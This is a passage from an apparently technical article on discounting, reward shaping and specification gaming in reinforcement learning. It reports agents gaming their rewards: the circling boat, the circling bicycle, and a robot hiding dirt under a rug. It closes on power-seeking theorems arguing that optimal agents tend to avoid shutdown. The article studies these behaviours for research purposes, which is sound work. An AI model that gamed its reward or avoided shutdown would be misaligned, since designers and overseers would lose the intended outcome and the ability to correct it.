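| 0.98 | 50.00 | 40.85 | Collect |
| 0.99 | 100.00 | 45.22 | Collect |

Pursuing the prize gives the higher return when 50γ¹⁰(1 − γ) is greater than 1. This expression rises from zero at γ = 0 to a peak of 1.75 at γ = 10/11, then falls back to zero at γ = 1. It equals 1 when γ is about 0.79 and again when γ is about 0.974. The designer therefore gets the intended behaviour only if the effective horizon is between about 5 and 38 steps.

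When γ is below 0.79, the agent collects forever because the prize is too far away. It also collects forever when γ is above 0.974, because the prize can never be worth more than 50, while the value of collecting forever grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but raising γ can change it only in the first. The boat-racing agent faced a similar choice between repeated rewards and finishing.

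The designer could raise the prize instead, but it would have to exceed 1 / (γ¹⁰(1 − γ)), which is 28.7 at γ = 0.9, 111 at γ = 0.99 and 1,010 at γ = 0.999. If the prize is below 28.5, pursuing it is not the best strategy at any γ.

One might expect a far-sighted agent to collect for a while and then go to the prize. Let C be the value of collecting forever and P the value of going to the prize at once. If the agent collects for k steps first, its return is

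(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹) + γᵏP = (1 − γᵏ)C + γᵏP.

This is a weighted average of C and P, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. If the prize is the better choice, each step of delay moves weight from P to C and lowers the return. At γ = 0.95, going straight to the prize returns 29.9, while collecting for 20 steps before going returns 23.6. If collecting is better, it remains better at every later step, so the agent never leaves.

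A deadline changes this. Suppose the episode ends after 100 steps and γ is 1. Collecting throughout earns 100, but collecting for 89 steps and then using the last 11 to reach and take the prize earns 139. As in the trap example, the agent needs a clock to follow this plan.

### When the best policy stops changing

Above 0.974, increasing γ does not change the best strategy in this example. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. The name comes from David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discount-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. For the vacuum cleaner it is only 0.535, above which tipping out the dust is better than docking.

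The proof, as Grand-Clément and Petrik present it, starts from the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The value curves of any two policies therefore either coincide or cross finitely many times. Since there are also finitely many deterministic policies, there is a last crossing below γ = 1, after which the order of the policies cannot change.

However, the order may change many times before then. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, and another gives 0, then 6, then −8. The second action is worth 6γ − 8γ², which exceeds 1 only when γ is between ¼ and ½. Below ¼, the agent discounts the 6 too heavily to wait for it. Between ¼ and ½, it chooses the second action because it values the 6 enough to wait and still heavily discounts the later loss of 8. Above ½, the loss counts for enough that the agent goes back to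 the first action.

Grand-Clément and Petrik extend this construction to any number of switches. For example, they can choose rewards so that the better of two policies changes at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A designer who raises γ several times and sees no change in the best policy therefore cannot conclude that γ has passed the threshold.

Calculating the threshold exactly requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't know. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove an upper bound that instead uses the number of states, the largest reward and the common denominator of the probabilities. This bound can be very loose. For the vacuum cleaner, with three states and a largest reward of 4, it guarantees only that the threshold is below about 1 − 4 × 10⁻²⁰.

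*Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) gets a much better bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. These comparisons give polynomials with a lower degree and smaller coefficients, which narrows down where their roots can lie. For the vacuum cleaner, combining the paper's limit on the coefficients with Cauchy's bound on the roots of a polynomial shows that the threshold is at most 0.98.

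No bound can be small for every problem, because in some problems the threshold is close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues cite examples with random transitions in which the effective horizon at the threshold grows like 2 to the power n/3, where n is the number of states. With 90 states, that would be on the order of a billion steps. A bound also cannot depend on the number of states alone. If the prize in the collect-or-finish example rises from 50 to 1,000, the effective horizon at the threshold rises from 38 steps to about 990, and a larger prize would raise it further.

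### Why a shorter horizon can do better

A designer who cares about the distant future might still want the agent to plan with a shorter horizon. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish the evaluation discount factor, which the designer uses to judge the result, from the guidance discount factor, which the agent uses to plan. If the agent has a perfect model of its environment, the only possible benefit of a lower guidance factor is less computation, but if it has estimated the model from limited data, a lower factor can also lead to a better policy.

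The reason is overfitting. An agent that picks the best policy in an estimated model may pick one that looks good only because of chance errors in the data, and this is more likely when more policies could be optimal. Jiang and colleagues show that γ controls how many there are. They hold the rewards fixed and count the policies that are optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, barring ties, because the agent takes the largest immediate reward in each state. The set never shrinks as γ rises. For γ close enough to 1, it contains at least |A|^(|S| − 2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, provided that the largest reward is not available in every state. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies.

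They also bound the loss from planning with a guidance factor γ when the evaluation factor is γ_eval. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

R(γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + 2R / (1 − γ)² × √[ln(2|S||A|N / δ) / 2n],

where R is the largest possible reward, N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state. The first term is the cost of ignoring the distant future, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second term is the cost of the inaccurate model. It grows with γ and shrinks as the agent collects more data.

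This bound explains the trade-off but is too loose for choosing γ. With ten states, two actions, 20 samples of each state-action pair, R = 1, γ_eval = 0.99, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds 170, although no policy's loss can exceed 100.

Jiang and colleagues measured the size of this effect in 1,000 randomly generated decision processes with ten states and two actions, judging every policy at γ = 0.99. The agent estimated its model from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions. The best guidance factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. The researchers also tested a planner that had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations. An intermediate planning depth worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

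More recent planners that learn a model with a neural network show a similar pattern. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 9 to 86 per cent lower than at the planner's usual 6 steps, because prediction errors had built up.

A shorter horizon can also stop the agent from choosing the strategy the designer wanted. In the collect-or-finish example, a designer who judges results at γ = 0.95 wants the agent to reach the prize, which is worth 29.9, compared with 20 for collecting. If the agent plans at γ = 0.6 because its model is poor, it collects forever. The random problems that Jiang and colleagues used were unlikely to contain a long unrewarded journey like this one, so the low values that worked there may not suit tasks with a distant goal. They suggest choosing γ by cross-validation, in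 which the agent plans with part of its data and the designer tests the plan on the rest, using the evaluation factor. This method performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every sample size they tried.

### Plans that an agent abandons

So far, each extra step of delay has multiplied a reward's weight by the same factor, γ. This is called geometric or exponential discounting. Under other discounting rules, an agent may depart from its own plan even though it has learned nothing new.

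Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with the finding that many people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, but prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after a delay of t a weight of 1 / (1 + κt), can produce this reversal. If κ is 1 and t is measured in weeks, then three years ahead the $20 is worth 20/157, or about 0.13, and the $50 is worth 50/160, or about 0.31, so the agent plans to wait for the $50. Its preference switches when the $20 is one week away. When the $20 becomes available, it is worth 20 and the $50 is worth 50/4 = 12.5, so the agent takes the $20.

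A geometric agent compares 20 with 50γ³ on both dates, because the extra wait from the earlier date multiplies both amounts by the same factor. It therefore makes the same choice on both dates, waiting for the $50 if γ is above 0.737 per week and taking the $20 otherwise.

Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if weights depend only on the delay from the present, geometric discounting is the only rule that guarantees consistent plans. Let d(n) be the weight of a reward n steps away. The agent now compares rewards at delays n and n + 1 by the ratio d(n + 1) / d(n). After n steps, it compares the same two rewards by the ratio d(1) / d(0). If these ratios differ, the agent will reverse its preference between some pair of rewards. If they are equal for every n, each extra step multiplies the weight by the same number, γ.

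Inconsistent discounting can leave an agent with no reward at all. In another example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can stop and take a one-off reward or move on to a larger one. The rewards are ½, ⅔, ¾, ⅘ and so on. Suppose the agent counts only rewards in the current step and the next one, with equal weight. It moves on from ½ because it plans to take ⅔, then moves on from ⅔ because it plans to take ¾, and so on forever, never receiving a reward. A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 stops at ¾, because ⅘ one step later is worth less to it than ¾ now.

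Game-playing programs often count rewards only a fixed number of steps ahead. Lattimore and Hutter say this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely, presumably because most games do not have rewards arranged like this. An agent that counts rewards up to a fixed date avoids the problem, because the date doesn't move as time passes. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent is consistent exactly when its weights for future dates stay in the same proportions. This allows an agent to become more far-sighted with age, for instance by giving a reward on date t a weight of 1/t², which is a form of power discounting. *Generalised Discount Functions* (2017) simulated agents with geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting in a simple decision process, and they behaved as the theory predicts.

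Changing γ partway through can also make an agent abandon its plan. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) gives an example in which this happens when the discount factor drops to 0.75. Raising γ can have the same effect. Suppose the agent in the collect-or-finish example sets out for the prize at γ = 0.9, and the designer raises γ to 0.99 when the agent is halfway there. If the agent can start collecting from wherever it is, collecting is now worth 100 and the prize only 47.5, so it starts collecting instead.

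An agent that can foresee such changes may have a reason to restrict its own later choices. Lattimore and Hutter compare this to a recovering alcoholic who pours away the drink in the morning to avoid temptation in the evening.

### Whether discounted return is a proper objective

Even a constant γ causes a problem when an agent cannot represent every policy. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument for continuing tasks, which have no natural end, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre. Researchers usually call a policy optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value from any state. When the agent can store a separate action for each state in a table, some policy always meets this standard. Large problems require function approximation, in which a neural network or another compact formula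 replaces the table. Then, as with hidden states, the policies that the agent can represent may not include one that is at least as good as the others from every state.

Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, X and Y, but must take the same action in both. Action L gives a reward of 1 in X and nothing in Y. Action R gives nothing in X and 1.1 in Y. At γ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y | Average reward per step |
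|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.50 |
| Always R | 5.21 | 5.79 | 0.55 |

L is better from X and R is better from Y, so the usual definition does not rank them.

One could rank the strategies by averaging their values over states, but someone has to choose the weights. If all the weight is on the starting state and the agent starts in X, L ranks higher, although R earns more per step for the rest of the agent's life. Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much importance to a state the agent may never visit again. They think it more sensible to weight each state by the fraction of time the agent spends there. With those weights, the average discounted value always equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ, so γ has no effect on the ranking. In the example, the weights are one half each, which gives 5.0 for L and 5.5 for R, exactly ten times their average rewards. Naik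 and colleagues therefore recommend maximising the average reward directly.

Q-learning does not automatically maximize average reward, because it picks the action with the highest discounted value in each state. Naik and colleagues give an example in which one action earns 1 immediately and another earns 2 after five steps. Q-learning chooses the immediate reward when γ is low and the delayed one when γ is high enough. In a problem small enough to store every action's value in a table, setting γ above the Blackwell threshold would ensure the highest average reward. But nobody knows the threshold in advance, and many learning algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

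The argument does not apply to every use of discounting. In episodic tasks the agent keeps returning to its starting states, so it makes sense to judge a policy from there. The value J(π) in the first section is an objective of this kind, and it ranks any two policies. Even in continuing tasks, a designer can choose fixed weights for the states. Solms (2021), in *Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes*, proposes weighting all states equally, among other options, and notes that the score depends on the weights chosen. Choosing the weights is then a decision about what the agent should achieve, much like choosing the reward.

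Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that average reward can jump when the policy changes only slightly, which is a problem for methods that improve a policy in small steps. For example, if the agent in the collect-or-finish example collects forever, its average reward is 1. If it leaves for the prize with a probability of one in a million at each step, it eventually finishes and earns nothing afterwards, so its long-run average is zero. Naik and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that the starting state stops mattering in the long run, but that assumption can be hard to check.

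The average also ignores anything that happens only once. An agent that maximises average reward would not finish the collect-or-finish task for any finite prize, and no finite penalty would stop it from breaking a vase on the way to a permanent income. Suppose a robot will earn 1 per step once it reaches its workplace, and it can either break a vase, for a single loss of 5, or make a detour that delays it by two steps. Both routes average 1 per step in the long run. Blackwell optimality favours the detour, because for γ close to 1 breaking the vase lowers the discounted return by about 5 and the detour lowers it by only about 2.

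## Designing rewards for distant goals

A discount factor close to 1 gives a distant goal enough weight to be worth pursuing, but the agent cannot learn from the goal's reward until it reaches the goal. If the designer rewards only the final result, learning may therefore take a very long time to begin. Designers usually address this by adding smaller rewards along the way, but these can change which strategy earns the most reward.

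### Why a reward at the goal is hard to learn from

Suppose an agent moves left or right at random in a corridor with a wall at the starting end. It needs n(n + 1) steps on average to reach a goal n cells away, or 110 steps for 10 cells and 10,100 for 100. The search takes far longer if a single mistake ends the attempt. If the agent must choose correctly between two actions 20 times in a row, random choices succeed about once in a million attempts. Until the first success, every attempt earns the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one attempt over another.

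Even when a reward or penalty arrives, the agent has to work out which of its actions caused it. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes this problem in a bicycle simulator. The agent turns the handlebars slightly back and forth, then receives a penalty because the bicycle falls over. Some of those turns may have caused the fall and others may have delayed it, but the penalty is a single number that doesn't distinguish between them.

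Randløv's agent could sense how far the bicycle was leaning, how that lean was changing, and the angle and speed of the handlebars. At each time step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and could shift its weight. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling. To spread that penalty across recent choices, the learning method kept a fading record of them. In typical applications, such a record loses half its strength about every 35 time steps. On average, the agent fell about 500 times before it learned to balance for 1,000 seconds.

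This agent fell often as a beginner, so it had plenty of feedback. But a beginner that has to ride to a distant place may never arrive, and so never receive the reward for arriving. Designers therefore add rewards for partial progress, which is called reward shaping. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between using reward to define the task and using it as "bread crumbs" that make the task easier to learn. Shaping can bring these two roles into conflict.

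### Two agents that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted their agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's explanation that the reward function actually rewarded this behaviour in his lecture slides on reward shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

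Suppose the agent earns 1 for every metre it gets closer to the goal and nothing for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 20 metres and the goal is outside that circle, half of each lap brings it closer by the circle's diameter, so it earns 40 per lap. Riding straight to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000. The agent can earn the same from 25 laps, and more if it keeps circling.

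Riding in circles may also have been easier to learn than riding straight. *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* (Cook, 2004) mentions a controller trained by reinforcement learning that still could not ride in a straight line after 1,700 practice rides.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the boat-racing agent, which played the video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

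The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward, but according to OpenAI they were the game's own scoring system. Randløv and Alstrøm could change their progress bonus and keep the reward for arriving, but removing the targets would have left the boat with little to learn from. OpenAI suggested training the agent to imitate human players, adding human feedback, or inferring a reward from many similar games. It warned that an inferred reward could also be wrong. If leaving the road carries only a small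 penalty in most racing games, for example, an agent might treat it as minor where the stakes are higher.

### Rewards based on a potential

Both agents could collect a reward, go back and collect it again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that removes this profit. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is then

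F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, a move that raises the potential by 3 earns 3, and the move back costs 3.

With discounting, the extra rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The sum telescopes because the γΦ(s₁) in the first term cancels the same amount in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the episode ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) is zero because the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. If it never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as T grows, as long as the potentials are bounded. In both cases the extra rewards total −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

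Every policy's value from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen points out that this preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

When an agent loops back to the same state, the extra rewards it collects along the way sum to zero if γ = 1. If γ is lower, a loop of n steps can leave a remainder of (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), but later extra rewards offset it, so the agent's total extra reward from s onwards is −Φ(s) whether or not it loops.

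Klassen gives an example with a bicycle on a line of four positions that leads to a goal. Each move along the line costs 1, the last move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. The designer can add a plain bonus of 3 for each move forward along the line. Alternatively, the designer can give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9 as well. (Subtracting 9 from all of them, to make the goal's potential zero, would not change the extra rewards here.)

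| | No extra reward | Plain bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move forward | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One move back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One move back and one forward | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal from the first position | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| The same, with 20 loops on the way | 57 | 126 | 66 |

With the plain bonus, each loop gives a net reward of 1, so the agent does best to put off the goal indefinitely. The potential-based reward encourages the agent to move forward just as much, but each loop gives a net reward of −2, the same as with no extra reward. Discounting can hide the flaw in the plain bonus because, as in the collect-or-finish example, the agent prefers the goal at moderate discount factors and prefers to loop only above about 0.995.

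Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the rewards except rescaling may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Reward Shaping*, a set of notes, traces the preservation result to Porteus in 1975 and credits Devlin and Kudenko with extending it in 2012 to potentials that change over time.

The theorem holds for any potential, but a good one approximates the best value the agent can get from each state. In one of Ng and colleagues' grids, each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated that the agent would make about 0.8 cells of progress per step, so their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A cell eight moves from the goal had a potential of −10.

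Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as a learner that doesn't receive them but starts with Q-values set from the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess about how good each state is, and the agent can correct that guess through experience.

### Shaping a faulty reward

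The guarantee preserves the best policy under the designer's original reward, even if nobody wants that policy. If OpenAI had added a potential-based reward for progress around the course to the boat's score, the returns from circling and finishing would have changed by the same constant, and circling would still have had the higher return.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) provides an experimental example. A robot on a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a disposal bin can either vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. The written reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty. This includes covered cells but excludes the bin's cell, so the maximum is 24. The intended reward counts only dirt delivered to the bin.

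Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, and their average final sensor counts were nearly the same. The policy that always covered dirt averaged 24.0 with no deliveries, and the one that always delivered dirt averaged 23.9 with 3.6 deliveries.

A neural network then learned by Q-learning on a single layout. Its reward was the change in the sensor count, plus a potential-based reward for approaching dirt or, when carrying dirt, the bin. It learned to cover dirt and delivered none to the bin. The potential-based reward could help it find dirt but could not make delivering dirt better than covering it.

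A second agent also received a penalty of 2 each time it covered dirt, and again if the episode ended while it was still carrying some. Covering a cell raised the sensor count by 1, so the agent now lost 1 overall each time it did this.

| | Sensor reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |
| Final sensor count | 23 | 23 |
| Reported rise in the count | 2 | 3 |
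| Units delivered | 0 | 2 |
| Units covered | 2 | 0 |
| Penalised events | 2 | 1 |

Over a whole episode, the rise in the sensor count equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events, because dirt can disappear from the sensor's view in only three ways: the robot delivers it, covers it or is still carrying it at the end. Osei uses this to show that stopping the robot after K penalised events guarantees that deliveries fall short of the rise in the count by at most K. The experiments used the penalty and did not test a limit on penalised events.

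By the same equation, if the penalty were 1 instead of 2, the undiscounted total of sensor reward and penalties would equal the number of deliveries. The agent never receives the intended reward directly, but the penalty supplies the information that the sensor reward lacks. To write that penalty, the designer had to know every way to fool the sensor.

The experiment is also weak evidence that the penalty itself caused the improvement. The second agent trained for longer, and half of each of its training batches came from a store of honest demonstrations, which Osei describes only as part of the fix. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the level of the first agent. Some of the figures also conflict. Osei reports that the second agent abandoned no dirt, but it was penalised once without covering anything, so it must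 have been carrying dirt at the end. Two agents that start from the same layout also cannot both finish at 23 if one raised the count by 2 and the other by 3.

### Penalties for each step

Designers often subtract a small amount from the reward at every step so that the agent will hurry. In a task that never ends, subtracting c from every reward lowers the value of all policies by c / (1 − γ), so their order doesn't change. In a task that the agent can end, the penalty favours shorter episodes, including those that end badly.

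Suppose an agent receives a penalty of c at each step. A goal 30 steps away gives a reward of 10, and a pit two steps away gives a reward of −5 and ends the episode. Without discounting, the return is 10 − 30c for reaching the goal and −5 − 2c for entering the pit.

| Penalty per step | Go to the goal | Go to the pit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.0 | −5.2 |
| 0.5 | −5.0 | −6.0 |
| 0.6 | −8.0 | −6.2 |
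| 1.0 | −20.0 | −7.0 |

The two are equal when c = 15/28, or about 0.54. Above that, the best policy is to jump into the pit.

A much smaller penalty can mislead an agent that is still learning. If the agent wanders for 200 steps before it finds the goal, it gets more reward from the pit whenever c is above 15/198, or about 0.08. At a penalty of 0.1, the best policy still goes to the goal, but the wandering agent gets −10 from reaching the goal and −5.2 from the pit. It may settle on the pit before it discovers the shorter route, as Jueng's +5 agent did. A bonus for each step has the opposite effect, as with the hopping robot that stood still to collect its reward for remaining upright.

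Potentials can cancel the incentive to quit. If every state has the same potential k, except that the final state has zero, the extra reward is −(1 − γ)k on ordinary steps and −k on the last one. A step penalty of c is therefore harmless if the penalty on the last step is c / (1 − γ) instead of c. At γ = 0.99 and c = 0.1, the last penalty would be 10, whether the episode ends at the goal or in the pit. But the penalty then no longer makes the agent hurry, so its only reason to hurry is that the goal's own reward is discounted.

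### What a reward on states cannot express

Abel and colleagues proved that for some tasks, no Markov reward function can specify what the designer wants. Such a function depends on the current state, the action and possibly the next state, but not on earlier history.

In one example, an agent alternates between two rooms, X and Y, and chooses action L or R in each. The designer wants it to use the same action in both rooms, but does not mind which. Each policy is named by its action in X followed by its action in Y, so LR takes L in X and R in Y. The designer therefore wants LL and RR to score higher than LR and RL.

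The agent visits the rooms equally often whatever it does, so each policy's value is the sum of one contribution from X and one from Y. LL and RR together include each action once in each room, and so do LR and RL. Therefore

V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL).

The scores of LL and RR add up to the same total as the scores of LR and RL. So no reward function can score both LL and RR above LR and RL, as the designer wants, whatever the value of γ. The designer could reward L everywhere, which would make LL the best policy, but RR, which is just as acceptable, would then score worst.

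Abel and colleagues give the example of a grid where the agent should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No suitable reward function exists for this task. They show that the same problem can occur when the designer ranks all the policies, or ranks sequences of states and actions. They also sampled 200 sets of acceptable policies at each setting in small random environments. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and this became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

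The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. The algorithm calculates the visit counts of each acceptable policy and of every policy that differs from one by a single action, then looks for rewards that rank the acceptable policies above the others. The designer needs to know the environment exactly. Even if a task can be expressed in each of two environments, there may be no single reward function that works in both.

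Enlarging the state can remove the limit. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that these results concern rewards that are Markov in the same state space as the environment. If the state in the two-room example also records the previous action, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent repeats that action. At γ = 0.9, LL and RR then have a return of 9, and the other two have a return of 0.

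In that example, the agent needs no memory to follow LL or RR, but other tasks require it. Ng and colleagues also used a grid where the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the state recorded how many it had collected. Including this count makes the state space up to five times as large, but without it the agent could not tell which flag to visit next.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proposes another fix, which is to use several reward numbers at once. For any given set of deterministic policies, there is always a list of rewards that picks it out, though the paper gives no algorithm for finding that list.

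### Rewarding outcomes or steps

A designer who rewards only the outcome doesn't need to know how to achieve it. Randløv gives the example of Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which learned by playing more than a million games against itself. By 1995 it was close to expert level, and it played one opening position differently from the experts. When people analysed the two strategies, they found that the program's was better. A reward for following expert advice at each move would have discouraged the program from finding it.

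Outcome rewards, however, carry little information about individual steps. If a task takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the whole task correctly in only 11 per cent of attempts, and the reward for a failed attempt does not show which step went wrong. Rewarding each correct step would show this, but it also encourages the agent to take extra steps. If each correct step earns 1 and the correct result earns 5, a four-step solution earns 9, while twelve correct steps that never reach the result earn 12.

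A potential can supply feedback on steps without creating this incentive. Suppose the designer sets the potential at 5 times the estimated chance of success. Without discounting, a step that raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 earns 1, and a correct step that leaves it unchanged earns nothing. A wrong estimate may slow learning, but the best policy stays the same because the extra rewards cancel by the end. This guarantee requires the agent to count later rewards, so it does not apply to training that scores each step only on immediate approval.

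The outcome can also be hard to define. For the Lego task, Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block.

Even a correct description of the outcome leaves out how the agent gets there, as with the robot that broke a vase on the short path to its prize. Here the designer wants to change the best policy, which a potential can't do. If breaking the vase lowered the potential by 5, the robot would lose 5 at that moment and get it back when the episode ended, whereas an ordinary penalty of 5 would be permanent.

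## Why long horizons can favour keeping options and control

The unintended strategies described so far each depended on a particular reward, state or evaluator, but some researchers argue that a few strategies would score well under almost any reward. An agent that has been switched off cannot fetch coffee, win races or prove theorems, so staying switched on helps with all three. Money, computing power and information are also useful for many different goals. The idea that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means is called instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave its best-known statement.

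A small example shows why the horizon matters. An agent can either settle where it is and collect that state's reward at every step forever, or travel for ten steps without reward and then settle in whichever of nine other states has the highest reward. If the ten states' rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the highest of the other nine averages 0.9. With discount factor γ, travelling therefore earns more discounted reward than staying for a fraction 0.9γ¹⁰ of all reward functions.

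| γ | Reward functions that favour the trip |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 54% |
| 0.99 | 81% |
| 0.999 | 89% |

The goals are the same in every row, but a more patient agent loses less by taking ten steps to reach a wider choice. Even as γ approaches 1, a tenth of reward functions still favour staying, because under those functions the agent is already in the best state.

### Power as an average over goals

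Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the informal idea into theorems about Markov decision processes. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in state s and V*(s) is the value of the best policy from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted sum of later rewards into a weighted average per step, which keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

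In their main example, an agent stands at a junction with three choices. It can shut down, which puts it in a terminal state forever. It can turn left, through an entrance, into a room with two cells, where it can stay in the lower cell but must return there one step after visiting the upper one. Or it can turn right, through another entrance, into a room with two cells, where it can stay in either cell or move between them. Once in a room, it can never leave. Each state's reward is again a random number between 0 and 1.

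After shutdown, the agent receives the same random reward at every step, and that reward averages ½. In the right-hand room it picks the better of two cells, and the better of two random rewards averages ⅔. From the lower cell on the left, it can move to the better of the two cells, but the step after that always returns it to the lower cell. Its average reward therefore alternates between ⅔ and ½, which gives a power of (⅔ + γ/2) / (1 + γ).

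| γ | After shutdown | Lower cell on the left | Either cell on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.667 |
| 1 (limit) | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.667 |

When only the next step counts, the left-hand room is as good as the right. Over a longer horizon, it also matters whether the agent can stay in a cell or only visit it.

### Swapping rewards between states

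These numbers depend on how one draws the reward functions. If every function drawn rewarded only the terminal state, that state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states.

Suppose some reward function makes turning left strictly better than turning right. If we swap the rewards of the left-hand entrance and cells with those of their counterparts on the right, turning right becomes strictly better, because the agent can do everything on the right that it could do on the left, and can also stay in the second cell. Each arrangement of rewards that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many arrangements favour right as left. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense, counting each arrangement equally.

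*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a reward function for this environment that favours shutdown. The terminal state gives a reward of 3, the two left-hand cells give 2 each, the two right-hand cells give 1 each, and the junction and entrances give 0. These eight rewards can be arranged in 1,680 distinct ways. For an agent that maximises average reward, the right-hand room is strictly best in 681 of them, the left-hand room in 417 and shutdown in 321. The other 261 produce ties.

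### Which results need a long horizon

Two of the theorems hold at every γ from 0 to 1. Both compare sets of visit counts, which here cover only states. If the visit counts available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power under most arrangements. If the visit counts available after one action include a copy of those available after another, the first action is optimal at least as often, provided the agent can reach the regions concerned only through those two actions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have such exact symmetry.

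Their broader results concern an agent that maximises average reward, which depends only on how the agent divides its time among states in the long run. If one set of these long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining patterns, the agent ends up in the larger set at least as often as in the smaller one. It follows that under most arrangements of reward, the agent will not stay in any given state forever. Since it can never leave a shutdown state, it will tend not to enter one. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run patterns within reach, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including those that are nothing like the game's score.

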